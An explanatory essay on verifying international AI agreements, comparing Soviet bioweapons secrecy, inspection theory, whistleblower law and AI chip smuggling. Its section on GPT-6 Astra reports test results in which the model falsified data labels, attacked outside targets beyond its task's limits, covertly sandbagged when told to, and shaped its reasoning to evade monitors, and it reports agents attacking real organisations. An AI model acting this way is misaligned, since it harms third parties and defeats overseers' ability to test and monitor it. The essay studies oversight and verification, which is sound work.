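Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Pasechnik revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

His account took years to confirm, and Moscow never fully confirmed it. The two governments protested in March 1990, and Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more occasions before August 1991 when their leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government to end the programme. Politburo records show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying that it existed.

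In January 1991, a joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described how the hosts cited quarantine rules to block access to parts of the institute at Obolensk, near Moscow. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visitors left more suspicious, but the hosts could still explain the fermenters and test chambers as equipment for vaccines and defence.

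Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992 and supplied further detail. That September, Russia signed the Trilateral Statement with Britain and the United States and agreed to open its military biological sites. Visits to some non-military sites followed on both sides. According to Leitenberg, Russian negotiators then obstructed the talks, which ended in 1996. Western aid programmes later gave outsiders access to the former Biopreparat sites and some assurance that the work there had become civilian, but the defence ministry's three main biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

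### What insiders supplied

A satellite photograph of a Biopreparat factory showed that it had fermenters, but not which germs the staff were growing or what the government wanted them for. Pasechnik and Alibek could explain the purpose of the work, name the institutes involved and describe how the civilian organisation served the military. Later visitors also learned from their accounts what to look for.

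Zilinskas notes that even senior Biopreparat managers lacked the clearance to learn how the top leadership made its decisions. They learned of some military plans by talking to army scientists, sometimes in relaxed moments. The official documents on the offensive programme remain secret, so historians depend heavily on insiders' memories.

Many of the staff also had reason to think their work was justified, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons too. The United States had in fact announced the end of its programme in 1969. It invited a Soviet delegation to some former weapons laboratories in 1972, but the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had made matters worse by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing programme, although Leitenberg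 concludes from interviews with former officials that the reports did not drive the Soviet decision.

Alibek has said that he believed the official Soviet claim that the United States had a biological weapons programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. An AI developer's staff may likewise keep quiet about a breach if they think every rival is cheating. Credible evidence that rivals are complying could therefore encourage whistleblowing as well as reassure governments.

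### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control by treaty. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on whether the two uses look alike, need the same development work and appear in the same places, and on how quickly a civilian facility could convert to military work. When distinguishability is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections.

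Integration is how widely a technology spreads through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who check a widely used technology may learn a lot about things the treaty does not cover, so governments are less willing to let them in. If a technology combines low distinguishability with high integration, an agreement needs close inspection that neither side will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

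Long-range rockets show that the military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles. The Americans wanted inspections to tell the two apart, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets stood on large, well-known launch pads. The two governments could then agree on missile limits without inspections.

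| Technology or practice | Can an outsider tell a prohibited activity from a permitted one? | How much else would an inspector learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes, since civilian space rockets use different sites | Little about the rest of the armed forces or the economy |
| Fermenters | Rarely, since the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon | Little about other weapons, but a lot about drug companies' methods |
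| AI clusters | A large cluster may be easy to find, but its work is hard to identify from outside | A lot about commercial products, research and possibly military work |
| AI safety practice | Rarely, since careful and careless developers use the same chips and can produce similar paperwork | A lot about how the developer builds and tests its models |

War on the Rocks, a national security publication, places AI clusters between missile silos and fermenters in how hard they are to monitor. A cluster is a large physical installation, like a silo, but it can do both permitted and prohibited work, like a fermenter. Neglected safety practice is at least as hard to detect as misuse of a fermenter, because a fermenter used for weapons has to contain the prohibited germs, whereas an omitted test may leave no physical trace.

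Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Their main concern is the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI, but an inspector enforcing a cap on training compute would only need to know how large a training run was, not who ordered it. States could also make clusters easier to tell apart, much as they did with rockets. For example, they could confine the largest training runs to registered sites. The prediction is more convincing for rules about a model's intended use or how carefully it was developed.

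Their historical evidence supports the general pattern but leaves room for judgement. They scored 24 technologies over 29 periods and rated the fit with their theory as strong in 23 of them. They rated only the Biological Weapons Convention as moderate, because under their theory an agreement in the dead zone should hardly ever happen.

They suggest that governments might do better to regulate what people do with AI than to limit what they can build. Harmful behaviour is often easier to observe, but by the time anyone sees it, the harm has happened. That would be a serious weakness for a principle meant to prevent an irreversible accident.

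### Why there is still no inspectorate

Biology made inspection difficult, but governments also chose to do without it. The Soviet Union would not accept on-site inspections under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had already given up biological weapons, thought they had little military value, and saw few reasons for the Soviet Union to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States might have refused the treaty if it had understood Soviet intentions better.

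Members later tried to add a verification protocol, but the effort had failed by 2002. Biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would expose valuable research. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the United States rejected one proposed method partly to protect proprietary information. Governments also worried about their biodefence laboratories, because research on protecting against a disease can help someone who wants to spread it.

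The members also argued over export controls. Since 1985, an informal group of countries called the Australia Group has coordinated controls on equipment and materials that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Several developing countries saw these controls as unfair barriers to peaceful trade and wanted the protocol to loosen them, while the Australia Group countries wanted to keep them. American controls on AI chips could cause a similar dispute, since a country that accepted inspections would probably expect access to the chips in return.

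Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because chemical plants are also hard to tell apart from outside and chemicals are used throughout industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues report that the chemical inspectorate can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of notification and that the state cannot refuse. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference between the conventions to the two industries. By the 1990s, chemical companies were used to regulation and had few secrets that inspectors could expose, while biotechnology companies were making new discoveries that competitors would have wanted to see. AI developers are much more like the biotechnology companies.

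### Laboratory staff as witnesses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale AI work. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The methods based on people could start sooner because the others need further research and new equipment.

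An engineer could tell inspectors about a hidden cluster or a training run that managers had deleted from the logs. A safety researcher could report that the company had left a dangerous test result out of its official account, which inspectors could not discover by counting chips. Interviewers could also question people separately and compare their answers, since a cover story works only if everyone who knows the truth sticks to it. The smallpox episode at Koltsovo shows how quickly a cover story can fail.

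Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider it unclear how well whistleblowing and interviews work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the people questioned can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but a government could also use them to find dissidents. AI companies have already suppressed whistleblowers in some cases, according to the same paper.

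The European Union offers the broadest legal protection. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds for a report. An employer who dismisses one of them must prove that the report was not the reason. Since November 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has run a confidential online reporting channel that accepts anonymous messages.

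However, the AI Act excludes models that a developer keeps for its own research, so an engineer worried about such a model may have no breach to report. An employee in California can send a message to Brussels but would struggle to use European employment protections against an American employer.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI company employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't cover contractors or most other staff, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct. In May 2025, Senator Chuck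 Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would also cover contractors and stop companies from using contracts to remove workers' rights.

These protections are much weaker when a government runs the project. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and the Whistleblower Directive does not override rules on classified information. An American with a security clearance can take a complaint to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but could face prosecution for giving the same secrets to a newspaper or a foreign inspector. If those officials support the secret project, the other parties to a treaty would not learn about it through a domestic complaint.

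Biopreparat gives a crude idea of how rarely people come forward under such conditions. According to FAS, it had between 1,000 and 2,000 scientists with expertise in deadly pathogens. If 1,500 worked there from 1974 until Pasechnik defected in 1989, the first defection came after about 22,500 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 knowledgeable staff would have about a 2% chance of a defection in any one year. If each of the 500 instead had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project that year, the chance of at least one report would exceed 99%. One defection can't establish a reliable rate, but the comparison shows how much the chance of a report depends on whether staff can come forward safely.

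A treaty could let staff report directly to an international body and forbid governments to punish them for it. A government secretly breaking the treaty might ignore that rule, so other members would also have to offer asylum to witnesses and their families. The accused state might call this an inducement to spy, as Iran has done with the American reward for nuclear information. Asylum would also help only people who could leave the country, and a government with a secret project would have good reason to restrict its staff's travel.

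## What inspectors with inside access learned about GPT-6 Astra

At Obolensk, the Soviet hosts kept visitors out of parts of the institute. OpenAI was far more cooperative with the outside groups that tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. It gave them the model before release and published their results, including some that were awkward for the company. Outsiders should therefore have been able to verify safety practice in this case, if they can do so anywhere.

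On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The level comes from the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for deciding what safeguards a model needs. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that Astra had reached it. The company slowed the release to add safety testing and gave the model to a limited set of organisations first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

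### Three days with Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception and sabotage, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. For two of those days it could also read the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem, which testers read for clues about why it did something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports the results.

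In one of Apollo's six scenarios, Astra worked on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models, and Apollo checked whether it falsified the data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, though, it repeated an earlier false claim to a human or held back a correction.

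Despite the drop from 36% to 0.17%, Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning how far the model does what its developer and users intend. Its reasons were the short testing period and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, it did so in 50.6%. Apollo could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

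A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it knows it is in a test. Then:

**rate when unaware = observed rate ÷ (1 − share of runs in which it was aware)**

If Astra was aware it was being tested in 50.6% of the data-labelling runs, the observed 0.17% would correspond to about 0.34% in the runs where it was unaware, which is still low. But the 50.6% counts only the runs in which Astra wrote down its suspicion. If it recognised 99% of the tests and mostly didn't write that down, the same 0.17% would imply a rate of 17% in the runs where it was unaware. Apollo's data can't rule out either figure.

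### Simulated attacks on other people's software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. An internet connection seemed to be available by accident. AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the exercise or launch a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people build into their own products. Models had recently carried out such attacks on real open-source projects. Other language models simulated everything outside the exercise, so Astra could not reach any real system.

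Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In the runs that AISI examined most closely, the chain of thought always included reasoning about the limits of the task, and Astra often then broke them. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after only automated replies.

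AISI reported in its own account on 28 September that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web. A clearer instruction alone had cut the rate thirtyfold, so a treaty that set a maximum failure rate would have to specify the test's exact wording and set-up.

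Evaluation awareness also makes these bad results harder to interpret. Astra's chain of thought often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If the model attacks only when it rightly concludes that nobody is at risk, the 12% figure is weak evidence of what it would do to a real company. AISI was cautious about accepting this explanation, because models from other developers had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated shortly before taking real unauthorised actions. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when Astra was released.

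AISI also used the tests described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). In these tests, the model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Astra sabotaged nothing and refused very few tasks. AISI warned that the model might act differently outside a simulation, and that the tests covered only a small range of bad behaviour.

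### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI had meanwhile run a test much like AISI's. It gave Astra some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a honeypot, an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both tests put a forbidden shortcut within reach of a model stuck on a hard security problem, but Astra's rate of taking it was zero in OpenAI's test and 12% in AISI's. An inspector who had seen only the honeypot result would have formed much too favourable a view of Astra. OpenAI cautions that its test involved just two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks.

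A more realistic method is to replay real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol generate a new one. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Examples included extracting a password-like credential without permission and weakening a safeguard on live software.

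Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written that it might be in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better on ordinary coding work at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about other settings. The exclusion would also miss any task in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

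A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that OpenAI is training away the failures it looks for while the underlying problem remains. The post cites findings from AISI and Apollo, which support doubts about how far Astra's good behaviour extends. It also claims that less serious flags were almost as common as before, but OpenAI's figures show a 30% fall, from 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% for Astra.

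### The model's written reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. The second finding complicates the first, because some of the evidence for better alignment comes from reading Astra's chain of thought, which now reveals less. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning and sometimes writes almost none.

OpenAI and AISI both measured how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. They gave it questions and told it how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can follow such instructions may also be able to leave out anything incriminating.

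| Measurement | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its chain of thought, OpenAI's test (reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Followed such an instruction, AISI's test | 93% | 48% |
| Difficulty of maths problems it solves half the time without written reasoning, AISI's test | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The last row gives "time horizons", which rate problems by how long they take a person. AISI thinks Astra's result may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. If the result is roughly right, Astra can do much more thinking without leaving any text for an inspector to read.

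The loss of readable reasoning matters most for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sabotage their own scores on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It also told them to avoid detection, and another model that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can sandbag covertly but not whether it would do so unprompted.

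Many proposed rules depend on capability scores, for instance by requiring extra security once a model can help with biological weapons. Inspectors could not rely on a low score unless they had grounds to believe that the model had done its best. A low score can also be misleading for a harmless reason, such as the model refusing to answer. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. Many of its failures were refusals, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers as a precaution, the score was 90%.

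More conspicuous misconduct was easier to catch. In a version of the honeypot test where OpenAI had told Astra to attack, monitors that could see both its actions and its reasoning detected every attack. In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own systems, a monitor that saw the full record and was set to flag anything suspicious almost always caught the model. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. An inspector should therefore ask for complete records of what a model did, which a developer can supply even if the chain of thought becomes useless.

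AISI did not establish whether Astra evades monitors in practice. It ran out of time to test Astra on long tasks with tools, and it makes no claim about how well monitoring works overall. It also had trouble seeing the model's reasoning through the ordinary customer interface, which provides only summaries. In long simulated cyber exercises, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### Where OpenAI's staff found more than the outsiders

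Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular did not see a successful attack on any fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did when they let up to 64 copies of the model work together. After 29 hours, the copies broke into a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections. They needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Success against hardened targets is central to the definition of the Critical level, so Irregular's tests alone would have given weaker grounds for that designation.

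The search for jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, had a similar result. Four private companies looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search, which could read the chain of thought and the internal safety policies, did find new ones, and the company says it has addressed them. Outsiders with the same information and computing power might have matched these results. When inspectors lack those resources, their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

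### Good results, a safe model and a proper process

The documents about Astra contain evidence for three claims that are easy to confuse: that the model behaved well in tests, that it is safe, and that OpenAI followed the process it had committed to. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

The honeypot result suggests that a model can do well in tests without being safe. Good results don't prove a proper process either. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, meaning one that works for many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI says it addressed the problem and the launch version passed OpenAI's own tests. But AISI could not properly test that version, so the claim that it passed rests on OpenAI's word.

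An AI system can also be safe even if it gets bad test results or its developer didn't follow the proper process. Astra might fail AISI's test by attacking targets it correctly recognised as fake, yet never attack a real company. A small translation program is probably harmless even if its developer broke the rule by skipping every required test.

Finally, a developer can test a model, disclose poor results, and still release it. OpenAI published AISI's finding about supply-chain attacks and its own finding that Astra was harder to monitor, then released the model with extra monitoring. This would fully comply with a rule that required only testing and disclosure. The wide spread in Astra's scores suggests that negotiators would struggle to write a further rule on which results should stop a release.

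Of the three claims, inspectors have the best chance of checking the one about process. They can establish who tested which version on what date, and whether the approval came before or after the results. They would need more than the published record, because OpenAI's leadership approved Astra's safeguards on the basis of an internal report that the public has only in summary. OpenAI also changed the system card six days after the release, adding a clarification that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. An inspector would therefore need an unaltered copy of what the decision-makers saw, and some technical proof that the tested model was the released one.

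### How long incidents went unnoticed

A model can do something harmful at any time, including when no one is testing it. In 2026, even developers with complete access to their own records took weeks to notice or report several incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start |
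| OpenAI agents probe a Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September | 6–11 weeks to notice, 12 weeks to report |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. METR, a research group that investigated afterwards, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified the source. A monitoring body would therefore benefit from collecting reports from victims, who may know of an incident before the developer does.

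The Medicare case is more worrying for an inspectorate. If an inspector had visited OpenAI on 18 July and asked about incidents in the past month, managers could have answered wrongly in good faith. A legal reporting deadline that ran from discovery would not have helped, because most of the delay probably came before discovery. An outside monitor would need the developer to preserve its agents' activity logs and let the monitor search them independently. The three cases are also only those that became public, and including any that nobody has noticed yet would make the typical delay longer.

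AISI had its own incident during a round of cyber tests, when agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the task had specified which simulated networks the agents could attack. According to the software developer Simon Willison, most of the others involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Willison considers the outcome unsurprising under those conditions. Nuclear inspectors do not usually risk setting off the material they measure, but an AI inspectorate would have to contain the powerful models it tests and report its own accidents too.

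### Embedded evaluators and auditors

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it. This could fix several problems with Astra's testing. Evaluators would have more than three days, and they could read the full chain of thought and test the final version as well as a near-final one. They could also examine models the company uses only internally, which the EU's rules may not cover.

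But embedded evaluators would see only the systems that the company connected them to, and could miss an undeclared training run in the same building. They would also depend on the company's goodwill, unless someone else paid them and they had a right to report to a regulator without the company's approval. Even then, they might not have traced the Hugging Face attack any faster, since OpenAI's staff already had the logs. They would need their own monitoring tools and people to run them.

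Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor who arrives once a year can compare a developer's records with its promises, and check whether staff ran the required tests and managers acted on the results. Auditors are used to checking claims about process like these, but they are unlikely to notice an incident in time. If incidents are equally likely on any day, the average wait until the next audit is six months. Developers also release new models between audits. AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and by September OpenAI had released both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. An annual audit would have to cover every model released since the last one, including those that customers no longer use.

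The White House accord of September 2026 provides for internal controls and an outside auditor at each of the six companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The auditor could find out whether a company has a working system for stopping a dangerous release, or whether its safety committee has no effect in practice. However, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Without a specific duty to report incidents, an auditor who found one might have nobody outside the company to tell. The accord would be more useful if it required auditors to inform the government and set a standard for what they examine.

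Each scheme leaves out a different group. Embedded evaluators would be present only at companies that invite them, which at the time of the pledges meant Anthropic and OpenAI. Illinois can bind only developers within its jurisdiction. The accord covers six American companies but none of the Chinese developers whose compliance an American president would most want to check. None of the schemes covers secret government projects or developers unknown to the auditors, though an unknown developer would still need to buy a large number of AI chips from someone.

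## Whether AI chips can be counted, judged by smuggling to China

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have continued to bring them in. The effort to stop the smuggling is the closest anyone has come so far to testing whether the world's AI chips can be tracked. It is harder than enforcing a treaty would be because China never agreed to the controls and has no duty to help, but easier because the American government has legal power over the companies that design the chips.

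### Why anyone can track chips at all

Four American companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, according to Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. China cannot make enough advanced chips even for its own companies, which gives those companies a reason to look abroad. Manufacturing is even more concentrated than design, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making over 90% of the most advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

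The chips are also expensive. In a set of Chinese purchases described below, 56 chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, 16,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six months, would cost nearly $500 million, not including the building. Purchases of that size leave invoices, shipping papers and bank transfers.

Chips are harder to trace once they leave the factory. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise about a report on chip tracking from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Most of this happens outside the United States, where American police have little reach.

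The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls. It relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers, and has what Transformer calls "extremely constrained resources". American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method only helps with shipments that someone already suspects.

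### Estimates of the number smuggled

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is a little over 2% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. If they were all as powerful as an H100, they would fill 28 clusters of 16,000 chips each.

Estimates like this start from the more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. The chips in those schemes set a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have each built statistical models to estimate the rest. The crucial unknown is what share of smuggled chips remains undiscovered. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half undiscovered and a million with 90% undiscovered.

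Published estimates therefore vary widely. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In May 2025, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimated tens of thousands a year. The later figures are higher, but nobody can say how much of the increase comes from more smuggling and how much from investigators finding more of it.

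Nvidia played the problem down in October 2026, saying that the authorities and the press had found only an "insignificant" amount of diversion, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The statement covers only detected diversion, so it could be true even if the total is very large.

Some advanced chips also reach China legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that export licences for certain chips would be refused with case-by-case review. Finding Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre therefore doesn't prove that they were smuggled. An investigator also needs to know which model they are, when they left the factory and whether anyone had a licence to sell them there.

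### Three routes in the public records

C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes three routes the chips probably take to China.

| Route | What C4ADS found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million, July 2025 to January 2026 | How the sellers got them |
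| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, 2023 to 2025 | Who used the chips in the end |
| Companies with hidden owners | Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 | Who ultimately owns it, and whether any of its chips went to China |

The university purchases are the best documented, because the buyers' records mention the chips. The institutions bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars and bought them through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The trade data are good evidence of a pattern, but C4ADS could count only shipments where the chips were listed in the shipping papers, and a careful smuggler would list them as something else.

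C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a network of owners who "may have ties" to China, but this does not show that the company smuggled anything. Infobae reports that American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, which says it obeys the export laws and will cooperate.

At $30,000 a chip, the first two routes account for about 500 of the 450,000 chips estimated for 2024 and 2025, or roughly one in 900. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the real volume. An inspectorate can use public records to decide which routes to watch, but they are close to useless for estimating the total.

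### The dummy servers

A criminal case shows how smugglers can get around inspections. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro, including a co-founder and board member, with diverting its servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations, which no court had tested at the time of publication. The company is not a defendant, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes.

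According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and produced false papers naming itself as the final user. A shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is at most 17,000 chips, and the true number would be lower because a server's price covers much more than its chips. This one scheme may have moved close to a 10^26-FLOP cluster in about three weeks.

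When the manufacturer's compliance staff came to audit the buyer's stock in August 2025, the real servers were already in China, and the conspirators had allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen and move labels and serial-number stickers.

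Nuclear inspectors guard against this trick by measuring what is in the container. The equivalent for chips is to choose servers at random, switch them on and send each chip a query that only a genuine chip can answer. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, testing one would have exposed the scheme. Even a thorough test needs to come with little warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises a bill in Congress for allowing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, since a smuggler who knows the date can prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection fits what prosecutors say happened in the warehouse.

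### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification lets an inspector check a chip's position from a distance. The usual proposal relies on how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into the chip and records which key belongs to which serial number.
2. A trusted server, at a known place, sends the chip a new random number over the internet.
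3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it straight back. Because the number is new, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The time limits how far away the chip can be:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 2 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal travelled for at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within about 200 km of the server.

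The method is hard to cheat because a smuggler can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light does in fibre. A radio link is somewhat faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would use a higher speed in the formula. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre. A reply in 2 milliseconds therefore rules out Hong Kong.

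A slow reply proves much less, because internet cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. A chip in the same city as the server might take several milliseconds to answer. A circle of 200 km around Hanoi reaches into China, so an inspector in northern Vietnam would need a quicker reply or a second server whose circle excluded the Chinese side. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

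*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that satellite positioning would be more precise than the timing method but easier to fake. IAPS thinks the timing method could be added to chips with software alone, and estimates that setting it up and running it for several years would cost under $1 million.

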